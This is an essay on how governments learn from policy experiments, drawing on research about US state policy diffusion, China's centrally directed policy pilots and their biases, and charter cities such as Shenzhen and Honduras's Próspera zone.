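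Economists had measured the effects of 37 of the policies that spread after 2000. The weight on party control was 0.59 for those with good effects and 0.62 for those with mixed, harmful or no effects, so party control mattered about equally to the spread of both. DellaVigna and Kim leave open whether the policies with good effects spread faster. Their main database leaves out repeals because they are rare. Their rarity is discouraging, since states that learned from failure would sometimes repeal failed laws.

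### Who copies success

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Craig Volden, 2006) tested whether US states copy programmes that work. It studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997 to give states federal money to insure children whose families earn too much for Medicaid but cannot afford private insurance. Volden paired each state with every other and examined when one changed its programme to resemble the other's between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to copy programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance than programmes that had not. They also tended to copy states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours.

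But evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies. So few other jurisdictions may end up copying an expensive programme, even if it works.

Comparing pairs of states may make a general drift towards common practice look like copying, because a state can move towards another only if they start out different. Frederick Boehmke described this weakness in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009). But drift alone would not explain why states moved towards the successful programmes, unless those programmes were also the most typical.

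States sometimes learn from failure too. In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002. He counted a policy as a failure if it did not get welfare recipients into work, reduce the number on welfare, or reduce poverty. If two states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. Learning was more common between ideologically similar states, and in states with more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better-paid members and more staff.

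Officials may judge a neighbour's reform by whether it reduced unemployment or by whether the politicians who passed it kept their seats. In a study of cuts to unemployment benefits in rich democracies, Gilardi found that right-wing governments responded more to the electoral consequences of other countries' reforms, and left-wing governments more to the policies' effects.

Experiments can test more directly whether officials are willing to learn, because researchers control what each official is told. For *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) surveyed local policymakers across the United States. The officials read about other towns' policies on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description stressed that the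 policy had worked, or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Even officials ideologically inclined towards a policy were less interested in learning about it from the other party.

This is encouraging, but asking for information is much easier for an official than adopting an opponent's policy. It also matters why a party label influences officials. If they use it as a shortcut for judging a policy, details of the policy's costs and benefits should make the label less important. Butler and Pereira point out in *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?* that if officials are simply imitating their own side, the details should make no difference.

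### Learning how to stay in power

Governments can also learn from one another how to hold on to power. In *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, Grumbach examined 16 policy areas from 1970 to 2014 and found that state laws had become more different from one another and depended increasingly on which party governed.

In a later book, *Laboratories against Democracy* (2022), Grumbach applied Brandeis's image to elections. American states run elections and draw most electoral districts, so a party that controls a state can make itself harder to remove. Grumbach scored each state from 2000 to 2018 on dozens of indicators, including how fairly its district maps turned votes into seats and how easily people could vote. Republican control lowered a state's score considerably, while polarisation and close competition between the parties had little effect. He argues that national networks of donors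 and activists help allied state governments share tactics.

A score like this depends on which laws count as undemocratic. Strict voter identification laws lower a state's score, for example, but Cantoni and Pons (2021) found that they did not reduce registration or turnout between 2008 and 2018. Grumbach's case is stronger on district maps. In Wisconsin's 2018 Assembly election, Democratic candidates won about 53 per cent of the vote but only 36 of the 99 seats.

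DellaVigna and Kim find that policies have spread faster since 2000, but the share reaching more than twenty states within ten years has not grown. Faster copying among states controlled by the same party would produce this pattern. Such copying can spread a method of rigging elections as easily as a good health programme. Mississippi's 1890 constitution disenfranchised Black voters, and better communication would have helped other southern states to copy it sooner.

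### The paradox of diversity

Even governments that want to learn from one another may be too different to do so. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* that large innovations usually come from accidents or from combining existing ideas. People with different beliefs and skills have more ideas to combine, but they find it harder to understand one another and agree on goals.

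In their model, each person can learn only a limited amount, b, and a group must cover M fields of knowledge. A specialist reaches a skill of b in one field but has no knowledge in common with specialists in other fields. Generalists all have the same knowledge but reach a skill of only b/M in each field. A larger population can support more specialisation, so a city can have kidney specialists while a small town needs a general doctor.

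The reviewed evidence is mixed. In one laboratory experiment, small "firms" developed private vocabularies and performed worse after they were merged. In a forecasting contest, diversity improved the results of large teams but harmed small ones.

Units of government face a similar trade-off. Louisiana inherited much of its private law from France and Spain, and it is the only American state that has not adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods. Other states can learn from its different legal tradition, but the differences make borrowing in either direction more work.

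How differences are distributed also matters. Schimmelpfennig and his co-authors cite evidence that conflict is most likely in countries with a few distinct groups, each large enough to compete for control. They expect the danger to be greater when resources are scarce, or when people think they are. A centre that gave each region its own way of life could create such groups. Having many small units would reduce the risk that any one could dominate, but small units can support fewer specialists to study what the others are doing.

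### What a centre could do, and what it would cost

A centre could require every unit to measure the same things in the same way. Sarah James compared how Texas and Washington State dealt with failed juvenile justice policies and concluded, according to PoliSciData's *How States Fail*, that officials need strong data collection before they will acknowledge a failure. Units that set their own standards may set them low. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, each American state decided what counted as "proficient" in reading. By 2007 about thirty states had set their fourth-grade standard below the national test's "basic" level.

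Whoever chooses the measure also decides what counts as success. A national reading test would probably make Amish schools look like failures, because it would not measure the way of life those schools exist to preserve. A central government could reduce this problem by requiring only a few basic figures, such as deaths, incomes and the number of people who leave, and letting jurisdictions publish others.

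A centre could separate a policy's effects from those of local conditions by introducing the policy in stages and choosing by lottery which jurisdictions go first. This would produce much better evidence than the American record, in which states choose for themselves when to act. It would also take that choice away from the jurisdictions, so a centre that wanted to preserve their independence would hold the lottery only among volunteers.

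Paying for research staff in every legislature would probably reduce independence the least, provided that each legislature hired its own staff and the centre could not withdraw the money. Staff who depended on the centre for their jobs would have a reason to recommend what it already favoured.

Party loyalty is harder to remedy. A centre could publish results without party labels, or highlight successes among each party's own governments, as Butler's experiments suggest. Abolishing parties would remove this bias, but officials might then copy whatever they thought the centre wanted, which is also a risk with China's local pilots. Voters would also lose organised opponents with a reason to expose failure.

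Shared legal forms would make it easier for jurisdictions to borrow from one another. The American Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws that any state may adopt, change or ignore. States lose little independence while adoption stays voluntary, but if many of them use the same drafts, there are fewer alternatives to compare.

Because units may copy harmful practices from one another, every unit needs minimum protections for fair elections, free speech and open records. The centre would then have to judge whether a unit's unusual constitution was an experiment or a way of entrenching its rulers. Schimmelpfennig and his co-authors describe a model in which harsh penalties for small departures from a norm lead people either to conform completely or to abandon the norm. Units might respond in the same way, so the penalties for breaching these protections should rise with the seriousness of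 the breach.

A centre may also decline to enforce such a floor. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not strike down district maps for favouring a party. The Court noted that Congress could act, but members of the House of Representatives often owe their seats to those maps.

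## Experiments directed from the centre: China's policy pilots

For more than forty years, China's government has tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. It can choose among 31 provinces and province-level cities and regions, 333 prefectures (mostly cities with the land around them) and 2,853 counties. The Communist Party controls the careers of officials at every level, and apart from special cases such as Hong Kong, local governments have only as much freedom as Beijing allows. No other central government has left such a full record of deliberately trying different policies in different places. China is not a singleton, however, because it has foreign rivals and can study other countries, as Deng Xiaoping did when he toured Japan and Singapore in 1978 while preparing his reforms.

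The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann named the method "experimentation under hierarchy" in 2008. In his account, local officials look for new solutions, while the central leadership encourages and protects them, selects the lessons that apply elsewhere, and keeps the process from fragmenting the country. The Party had worked this way before it governed China, introducing land reform region by region in the 1940s because it could not manage the whole territory at once. Deng and his colleague Chen Yun made trials a regular part of national policymaking in the 1980s and 1990s.

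### How a pilot works

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the procedure. A central ministry publishes general guidelines, which other ministries or the State Council, China's cabinet, also sign if the subject crosses departmental boundaries. The centre then chooses the sites, known as experimentation points, usually by naming provinces and letting them pick the cities or counties. In about 40 per cent of pilots, local governments can volunteer for at least some of the places. Each site publishes its own plan, so a pilot may differ between cities.

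The ministry reviews the results and may add further waves of sites. An average pilot has just over two waves and lasts a little more than two years. If the centre considers a pilot successful, it names some of the sites demonstration zones and promotes their methods to the rest of the country. Chinese officials call this going "from point to surface". A central document then makes the policy national. A failed pilot stops spreading, but the government rarely cancels it outright. This spares local officials embarrassment and may make them more willing to take part, but other places learn little from the failure because nobody explains it.

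In 2011 China's government began trials of emissions trading in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing and two provinces, which led to a national carbon market in 2021. A trial of insurance against agricultural catastrophes, which began in 2017, reached 14 provinces in two waves but did not become national. The government also gave a few places, most famously Shenzhen, broad powers to test bundles of policies.

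Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 pilots between 1980 and 2020. Of those that had finished, 54 per cent became national policy. According to *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2023), some scholars see pilots as a way for central planners to demonstrate that a policy is correct. That may describe some of the 31 per cent of pilots for which the centre had published a national timetable before the trial began. But if the centre had wanted only a demonstration, it would have adopted nearly all of that group, and more than a third had not become national policy by the end of the period.

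### Household farming

Some of China's most important reforms began without any guidelines. Under collective farming, villagers worked the land together and shared the harvest, so a family gained little by working harder. In late 1978 eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land among their households. Each household would deliver its part of the state quota and keep whatever else it grew. National policy forbade this, and Mao had ended a similar practice in Anhui in 1962. This time the province's Party leader, Wan Li, protected the farmers who tried it. Harvests rose, and other districts copied the practice. The central leadership first tolerated household farming in poor and remote areas, then endorsed it for the whole country in 1982. By the end of 1983 nearly every farming family worked under some version of it.

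Heilmann's term fits the later stages, because household farming needed senior protectors and could not have spread nationwide without Beijing's consent. But the idea came from people who were breaking the rules. In *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, Chen, Li and Zhu (2024) argue that many other reforms also started with farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials, and that the usual picture of a powerful centre conducting a grand experiment is misleading. They find that changes from below were associated with faster productivity growth, and changes from above with faster capital accumulation. Places where people pushed for reform may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the origin of a reform caused the difference. Still, household farming would probably have come much later if China had tested only what its ministries proposed.

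### Trials staged for the judge

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, says that pilot sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang checked this by comparing income per head in participating and non-participating places in the year before each pilot. The participating places were richer in 80.7 per cent of the pilots, compared with the roughly half expected if the choice had been representative. These figures come from the 2021 working paper, and the abstract of the version in the Journal of Political Economy, Wang and Yang (2025), gives the main findings without numbers.

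The bias towards rich places was slightly stronger in simple pilots than in complicated ones. This suggests that it did not arise because rich places tend to have more capable administrations, which would be a good reason to start there but should matter most in complicated pilots. The bias was also stronger where the centre had not set a national timetable in advance, which is where the centre had most to learn.

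Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to careers and personal connections. City leaders who took part in a successful pilot were 22 per cent more likely to win promotion, while a failed pilot brought no such advantage. Leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more pilots. When a new minister had once worked in a province, his ministry assigned it about 29 per cent more pilots than before. The centre also avoided places with recent unrest, so it seldom tried a policy on the people most likely to object to it. Pilots that accepted volunteers had less representative sites than those in which the centre assigned every place. This is a problem for a centre that wants to respect its units' independence, because relying on volunteers leaves the units more freedom but gives the centre worse evidence.

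Local officials also worked to make their trials succeed. Each additional pilot led a county to spend about 5 per cent more in the relevant part of its budget, and the increase was larger where leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. Counties outside the trial made no similar effort when the policy became national.

None of this would matter much if the centre took it into account. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang used windfalls from land, which improved a county's results during a trial but had no connection with the policy's merit. Chinese counties earn revenue when they convert farmland for building, and flat counties can convert more land than hilly ones. Demand for building land varies with national interest rates, so a change in rates gives flat counties a larger windfall than hilly ones, for reasons that nobody running the pilot controls.

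When a windfall doubled a participating county's land revenue in a given year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. This would not have happened if the centre had discounted this kind of luck. Lobbying could explain part of the effect if lucky counties used the money to press for adoption, but the centre would still have been responding to something other than the policy's merit. A second test used changes of local leader after a pilot had begun. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

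Trials therefore made policies look better than they were. Wang and Yang estimate that the effect of a policy on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the trial sites once it went national. Even honest trials would produce some decline, because a government that adopts the policies that did best will adopt some that were merely lucky. But among counties that had not been in a trial, those that resembled the trial sites gained more from the national policy. Since most sites were rich, this tended to widen the gap between rich and poor regions.

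A pilot on county finances shows how expanding a policy in waves can reduce the bias from testing it first in favourable places. From the early 2000s the central government let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures between them, to encourage growth. The first counties to take part were much richer than average, and counties of that kind benefited, so a decision after the first two years would have rested mostly on successes. Later waves brought in poorer counties, whose economies did worse under the change. Wang and Yang calculate that national adoption would have had no net effect, with gains in some counties offsetting losses in others. The government ended the pilot in 2015, after it had reached 1,246 counties, and did not adopt the policy.

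China's worst experience of faked results came before the modern pilots, during the Great Leap Forward of 1958. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and some moved the rice from several fields into one to impress visiting leaders. The government took grain from the villages based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The reformers of the 1980s usually tried a policy in a few places first and left its details open. Local officials still had reasons to exaggerate, but a bad policy could do far less harm before the centre found out.

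Wang and Yang suggest that China may have too many policy experiments, because officials competing for promotion want credit for running them. A federation, by contrast, may have too few because of free-riding.

### Where local policies come from

Formal pilots are only a small part of what China's local governments try. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, collected 3.7 million policy documents and official work reports. They took policy names from prefectures' annual reports, discarded vague slogans such as "promoting environmental protection", and searched the documents for the first appearance of each name. This gave them 115,679 policies in force between 2004 and 2020. Officials may relabel a borrowed idea as their own, which makes names an imperfect guide to policies, but the main results held when Luo, Wang and Yang grouped similar policies together.

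Local governments originated 82 per cent of the policies. Almost a third of these never spread beyond the place where they began, and about a quarter eventually became national policies or central pilots. The centre could respond to a local policy by vetoing it everywhere, endorsing it for wider trials or making it national. Usually it did nothing, and the policy either spread from place to place or died out.

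Individual officials drove much of this activity. China moves its local leaders around frequently, so Luo and colleagues could compare the same leader in different places and the same place under different leaders. Differences between leaders explained five times as much of the variation in innovation as differences between places. When the leader of the prefecture where a policy began left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by 41.6 per cent and did not recover. The policy had not changed, but nobody had a career reason to promote it any longer. Whether a Chinese policy spreads therefore depends on having an ambitious sponsor as well as on how well it works.

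Ambition can also discourage leaders from copying each other. Prefectures with similar economies tended to have similar policies, as one would expect if they were learning from each other. But leaders with similar backgrounds, who were likely to be competing for the same promotions, copied each other slightly less. Luo and colleagues cite Beijing's refusal to adopt Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates. On average, the chance that one prefecture would copy another fell by only 1.2 per cent when their leaders' profiles were one standard deviation closer.

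### The turn after 2013

When Xi Jinping became the Party's leader in late 2012, people in Beijing commonly complained that the government's orders never got beyond the leadership's compound. Xi made fixing this a priority. He set up Central Leading Groups, committees that took charge of particular areas of policy, and chaired the one on reform himself. Luo and colleagues compiled figures that show how local government changed.

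| Measure | Before 2013 | After 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefectures adopting a typical central policy within three years | About 10 | Nearly 30 |
| Prefectures adopting a typical local policy within three years | About 5 | About 5 |
| Central policies as a share of those a prefecture carries out | About 30% | 42% by 2020 |
| Similarity of local documents to the central original | Low | Roughly double |
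| Effect of more innovation on a leader's chance of promotion | 8.2% higher | No detectable effect |
| Effect of more compliance on a leader's chance of promotion | No detectable effect | 7.8% higher |

The last two rows show the effect of a one standard deviation increase. Local economic growth also helped leaders win promotion, but the change from rewarding innovation to rewarding compliance remains after allowing for growth. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had specifically punished innovators and found none, so ending their rewards was apparently enough to discourage them. They acknowledge that other conditions in China changed over the same years, though central control tightened in six policy areas after each received its own leading group, and the groups started at different times.

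Xi himself had done well under the old system. While he was Party secretary of Zhejiang, from 2002 to 2007, the province ranked first in the country for innovation on this index and sixth for compliance.

Local experiments continue, and new local policies still spread at their earlier rate, but they now make up a smaller part of what prefectures do. The number of new formal pilots peaked at 76 in 2013 and had almost halved by 2020, which Wang and Yang attribute partly to ministries taking direct control of their local branches. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, Tsai and Lin write that industrial policy under Xi begins when the centre publishes a document permitting local governments to devise policies in the direction it has set. Local governments then report back on their experience. This process doesn't allow them to try a practice that Beijing forbids,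 as it once forbade household farming.

A centre may grant latitude because it lacks the means to govern closely, and take it back once it has them. China's village elections seem to have followed this course. Monica Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, in research reported by the American Economic Association, argue that autocrats may allow limited democracy while their bureaucracies are weak and undermine it as those bureaucracies become more capable. Beijing also knows far more about its localities than it did in 1980, yet Luo and colleagues find that industrial policies that began locally still suit local conditions better than those from the centre. If that is right, a centre can become confident enough to withdraw local governments' freedom before it knows enough to do without it. China's local governments had no independent court where they could challenge such a withdrawal.

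### Estimating the cost

To measure the drawbacks of centralisation, Luo and colleagues turned to industrial policies, whose aims are easier to measure than those of, say, free school lunches. They first scored how well each policy suited the place that adopted it, using investment over the previous ten years. A policy to promote batteries would score 2 in a city whose existing industries gave it twice the national average strength in supplying battery makers, relative to its other industries. They based a second score on the industries that private investors had already chosen. By these measures, top-down policies matched local conditions 18 to 22 per cent less well than policies from below. For example, a central push for wind farms reached provinces with little wind.

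They then compared output, exports and patents before and after each policy, and asked whether the gains were larger in industries that had suited the city beforehand. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole city in a given year, such as a recession or a new mayor, as well as national changes in each industry and lasting differences between a city's industries. Policies that suited the city worked better. In a summary of the research, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate that the mismatch led to losses of ¥400 billion in output, ¥32 billion in exports and around 750 patents annually. Centralisation also had a benefit, because officials no longer avoid a policy for fear of helping a rival when the order comes from Beijing, but the losses were more than four times as large.

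They call the economic cost huge, but ¥400 billion is only about 0.4 per cent of China's gross domestic product in 2020, and lost output overstates lost income because it includes the value of materials. The method also favours local policies to some extent, because it scores a place by what its industries already do well. A central plan to build a new industry from nothing will look like a poor match at the start, even if the industry later succeeds. The calculation also leaves out possible gains from central control in areas such as national security. But it may understate the cost in other ways, because it covers only industrial policy and can't count reforms that officials never tried because such reforms no longer helped their careers.

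### Questions that pilots could not settle

Some subjects were never open to local experiments. Foreign affairs and defence belong to the central government alone, as they do in most federations. The Party also did not let any province test rule by another party, courts independent of the Party or a free press, and these limits mattered more for correcting errors. In 1979 Deng listed the Party's leadership among four principles that nobody could challenge. These restrictions protected the central leadership rather than the people in the provinces.

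The Party limited local experiments with elections. Villages could elect their own committees, which have few powers and are not formally part of the government. In December 1998 the voters of Buyun, a township in Sichuan, went further and directly elected the head of their government. An official newspaper soon called the vote unconstitutional, and in 2001 the Party leadership ruled out elections of this kind.

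The centre could also allow a trial on a sensitive question and then ignore the result. In 1985, despite the one-child policy, it let farming couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. By 2000 the county's population had grown more slowly than the country's. The government did not announce until October 2015 that all couples could have two children.

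## Charter cities and special zones

Unlike China's pilots, which changed the rules in places where people already lived, a charter city would start with empty land and new rules, and people would decide whether to move there. The economist Paul Romer, who named the idea, proposed it in *Why the world needs charter cities* (2009) as a way for poor countries to escape bad rules. Romer argued that big improvements in rules used to come when new governments appeared, but that this has largely stopped. Under a singleton it would stop completely unless the centre licensed new governments itself.

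### Romer's bargain

According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Charter Schools Now Charter Cities*, a charter city's host country provides the land, a source country provides the people, and a guarantor country assures everyone that the charter will be respected. One country can play several of these roles. Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World* gives the example of Canada acting as guarantor for a city in Haiti.

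Because the land is empty, nobody has to live under rules they did not choose, and there are no local interest groups to block reform. The charter sets out the rules newcomers are agreeing to. A guarantor is needed because the host may break its word. A government with a poor record can promise low taxes and honest courts, but once investors have built a port, which they cannot move, it can raise the taxes and replace the judges. Investors who foresee this will not build. If a guarantor such as Canada ran the courts, the host could not take them over without a dispute with Canada.

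Most advocates have since replaced the guarantor with a private developer. Schukraft and Bernard describe this newer version in an assessment for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The host grants legal autonomy to a thinly populated site, and a developer buys the land and builds roads and power and water systems. They then appoint a city council, perhaps with some seats for local people or outside auditors. The developer leases the land to firms and residents, so it profits if good rules raise land values and loses money if the city fails.

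### Three reasons to build one

Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, debated the purpose of charter cities with several critics and allies at Cato Unbound. Tom W. Bell, an ally, thought the main benefit was competition. He thought zones might be governed well or badly, but those that must compete for residents and businesses have a reason to improve. Lutter ranked competition last, behind importing good government and running cheap experiments.

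He argued that economists roughly agree that the rule of law, property rights and an open business environment make countries rich. Many governments cannot introduce these nationally because powerful groups profit from the existing rules. A new city has few such groups, and its developer has a reason to lobby for reform.

Experiments are useful for reforms whose merits nobody yet knows. Lutter's example is the Harberger tax, under which owners declare the value of their property, pay tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At a rate of 5 per cent, a family that values its house at $100,000 pays $5,000 a year. Declaring $60,000 would save the family $2,000 a year, but a stranger could then buy the house for $60,000. The tax might lead to better use of land, or it might just make people afraid of losing their homes. Imposing it on a whole country would cause turmoil, but a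 new city could try it on people who had agreed to it.

Lutter ranked competition last for two reasons. First, he argued that even if competition is valuable, the world does not necessarily need more jurisdictions, because large states spread the cost of defence and have bigger internal markets. Second, he thought the famous successes owed little to competition, and credited Hong Kong's to British rule and particular administrators, Singapore's to Lee Kuan Yew, and Shenzhen's to Deng Xiaoping and to Hong Kong businessmen looking for places to invest.

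Lutter's argument implies that a singleton could enjoy most of the benefits of charter cities without outside rivals, but his own examples count against this. Hong Kong imported its institutions from Britain, and Shenzhen drew its investors from Hong Kong. A singleton could import good government only from its own units, and only if it had let them govern differently.

The economist Lant Pritchett doubted that the model could work. He argued that a state with good institutions does not need a charter city, and that a state with bad ones will plunder or otherwise undermine it. He conceded that special zones had worked in China, but apparently nowhere else in forty years.

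### Shenzhen

In August 1980 the standing committee of China's national legislature approved regulations for special economic zones in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong. Tens of thousands of people were trying to slip across the border each year, and provincial leaders wanted the zones partly to give them a reason to stay. The largest zone, Shenzhen, covered about 300 square kilometres and was exempt from several rules of the planned economy. Some of these exemptions later became national policy.

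| Exemption in Shenzhen | What happened nationally |
|---|---|
| Foreigners could own a firm outright | A 1986 law allowed this throughout China |
| Firms could hire workers on fixed contracts, not for life | State firms had to use contracts for new workers from 1986 |
| The city could sell rights to use land, and held a public auction in 1987 | A constitutional amendment permitted such sales in 1988 |
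| Firms paid 15 per cent tax on their profits | Other favoured areas received the same rate, but a 2007 law phased it out and set a standard rate of 25 per cent |

According to Cato Unbound's essay, China also extended policies similar to those of the special zones to 14 coastal cities within four years, to three river deltas the year after, to the Pudong district of Shanghai in 1990, and to the capitals of the inland provinces in 1992, by which time the zones were no longer very distinctive.

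Beijing could have taken back Shenzhen's powers, since the national legislature could repeal the regulations it had approved and the Party could dismiss the officials who ran the zone. Critics inside the Party compared the zones to the foreign concessions of the nineteenth century, and in 1985 Deng still called Shenzhen an unproven experiment. Its only real protection was that powerful people wanted it to succeed. Unlike the residents of Romer's charter cities, Chinese citizens could not freely opt in. They needed a permit to pass the guarded fence that separated the zone from the rest of the country.

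Income per head in Shenzhen rose from about $122 a year in 1980 to $13,196 in 2008, according to World Bank figures cited by Schukraft and Bernard. Schukraft and Bernard are much less sure how far Shenzhen changed the rest of China. Foreign countries that wanted to trade with China were pressing for the same reforms. Household farming had also spread across the country before the coastal cities opened, so China's leaders already had evidence that markets could work.

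### Honduras

Romer first took his idea to Madagascar, where the president agreed in 2008 to two charter cities. The president lost power within months, after protests over a separate plan to lease a huge tract of land to the South Korean company Daewoo. The new government denounced Romer's project as treason.

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow special development regions. Romer expected to sit on a Transparency Commission that would supervise them, but the government never legally created it, and a state agency signed a preliminary agreement with a private company. Romer withdrew in September 2012, and the Supreme Court struck down the law in October. According to PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, a hostile account on an activist site, in December Congress removed the four judges who had opposed the regions, and in January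 2013 it amended the constitution again to create similar zones called ZEDEs. An organic law followed later that year, and the reconstituted court upheld it.

A ZEDE could have its own taxes, courts, labour rules and police, under a committee appointed by the president's government. Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first to open. The American company behind it signed a legal stability agreement with Honduras in March 2021. Thirteen months later, under a new president, Xiomara Castro, Congress passed one decree to remove the zones from the constitution and another to repeal the ZEDE law. These dates come from the *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. The company took its case there in December 2022 under a regional trade treaty with the United States. It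 claimed up to $10.775 billion and asked Honduras to honour a guarantee of 50 years of legal stability, according to El Periódico Honduras' *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022).

On 20 September 2024 Honduras's Supreme Court unanimously declared the constitutional amendment and the ZEDE law unconstitutional because they violated articles that cannot be amended. But the judges voted only eight to seven to void the zones from the start, as if they had never legally existed, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

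In the arbitration, Honduras objected that the company should have gone through Honduran courts first. The tribunal rejected this in February 2025, mainly because the treaty makes investors give up local proceedings before they start arbitration, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. By October 2025 the company had cut its claim to $1.63 billion. Revista EyN's *Próspera ZEDE redujo 85 % el monto reclamado en arbitraje contra Honduras* reports that the Honduran state took the cut as a sign that its case was strong but gave no details about the reason for it.

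Castro's government had left ICSID in August 2024, and her successor, Nasry Asfura, brought the country back in August 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* quotes an arbitration specialist who expects an award in 2028. Próspera continued to act as a government, swearing in a "civil prosecutor" in September 2026. His duties include enforcing its statutes and collecting unpaid taxes, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026). Within a week, the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing him and the official who swore him in of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera proposed talks the next day. The state's chief lawyer said in October that he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling.

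At the end of October, Próspera's firms were still operating, but without the legal framework that had attracted them. Próspera peaked at about 600 registered firms and 3,500 jobs, according to its chief executive in El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras*. For 2026, Honduras kept only one of the two law firms defending it against the claim, for $150,000 a year, according to La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026).

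On paper, Próspera was far better protected than Shenzhen. It had a constitutional amendment, a stability agreement and a treaty, while Shenzhen had only its rulers' support. Próspera's investors may still win compensation, but an arbitration award cannot restore the city's power to govern.

### How much a new city would teach

Schukraft and Bernard examined whether charter cities would be worth a philanthropist's money. They had no true charter cities to study, so they relied mainly on a World Bank study of special economic zones, which estimated growth from the brightness of lights at night. Only 65 of the 346 zones clearly outgrew their countries, and the median zone grew slightly more slowly than its country. The zones' policies and design had little effect on their growth. Schukraft and Bernard point out that the study covered only zones of up to ten square kilometres and that larger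 ones tended to do better, so its results may understate what a whole city could achieve.

Researchers estimate that over 50 years charter cities would return an expected 127 times the money spent on them, with a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a negative return. The charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, typically return about 1,000 times on the same scale. The researchers warn readers not to take their models literally, and the models leave out whatever the rest of the world might learn from the cities.

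However, they doubt that new cities are a good way to learn. Negotiations would take years and construction perhaps a decade, and the city would have to run for at least another decade before anyone could judge it fairly. Each would cost between $500 million and $10 billion, so there would be few of them, and they would differ in too many ways to compare clearly. Investors already facing such risks would probably prefer familiar rules to untried ones. A reform zone, which changes selected laws in an existing place, could produce much of the same information sooner and for less money. In a scheme under discussion in Vanuatu, for instance, national law would apply by default, but the company managing a zone could change particular laws there.

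A singleton could pay for many more cities and assign them different rules at random, but it could not make them develop faster. Good sites may also be scarce. Romer hoped for 50 charter cities, and the urban planner Alain Bertaud replied that the world does not have 50 very good locations left.

Reform zones change the rules for people who already live there, a drawback that this comparison omits. Everyone in a new city has at least chosen to come. That choice makes the experiment easier to justify but harder to learn from, because people who move to a city with a Harberger tax are probably those who mind it least. Their contentment would be weak evidence of how reluctant homeowners would react to a nationwide tax.

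### Who chooses the rules

The democratic objection to charter cities is that investors may choose the rules residents have to live under. The developer and the host government appoint the first council before most residents have arrived, and Schukraft and Bernard are unsure that local people would get a seat on it. Sarah Moser, a geographer at McGill University, complains that many new-city projects "are not accountable to any public". El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reports that Próspera's critics see it as an enclave of corporate power with little democratic control. Some advocates of charter cities told Schukraft and Bernard that autocracies might make better hosts, because autocrats stay in office longer and face fewer constitutional limits.

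The reply to the democratic objection starts from Romer's definition in *The world's first charter city*, under which the land is uninhabited and people choose whether to live under the charter. A poor family that turns down the city is no worse off than before, and one that accepts presumably expects to gain. Millions of people have moved to Dubai, where they cannot vote, because they preferred it to home. On this view, forbidding a charter city because it is undemocratic takes an option away from people who have few.

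Opting in is a good justification for adults who can afford to leave again, but it does not cover the neighbours. The village of Crawfish Rock, beside Próspera, protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted it. Nor does it cover children born in the city, or residents who have put their savings into a house there when the company changes the rules. A compensation clause of the kind Nozick suggested would help the homeowner more than the child. Other Hondurans did not opt in either, although their government had given up some of its power to tax and police part of the country. The fifty-year commitment spans more than twelve Honduran presidential terms, and a Congress that had just dismissed four judges was poorly placed to decide what later voters should have to accept.

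The fact that residents chose to move to a charter city justifies its unusual commercial rules better than it justifies a company's permanent power to govern them. If residents gained control of the council as the city grew, much of the objection to the company's power would disappear, but investors would lose some of the certainty they were paying for.

### What such a city could test under a singleton

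A singleton could let new cities test commercial rules, such as land taxes, business licences, building codes, bankruptcy law and private arbitration. It would risk little, because it could close a failed city or copy a successful one without giving up any authority. Even China's Communist Party, which was hostile to private property, tolerated experiments of this kind in Shenzhen and adopted the results.

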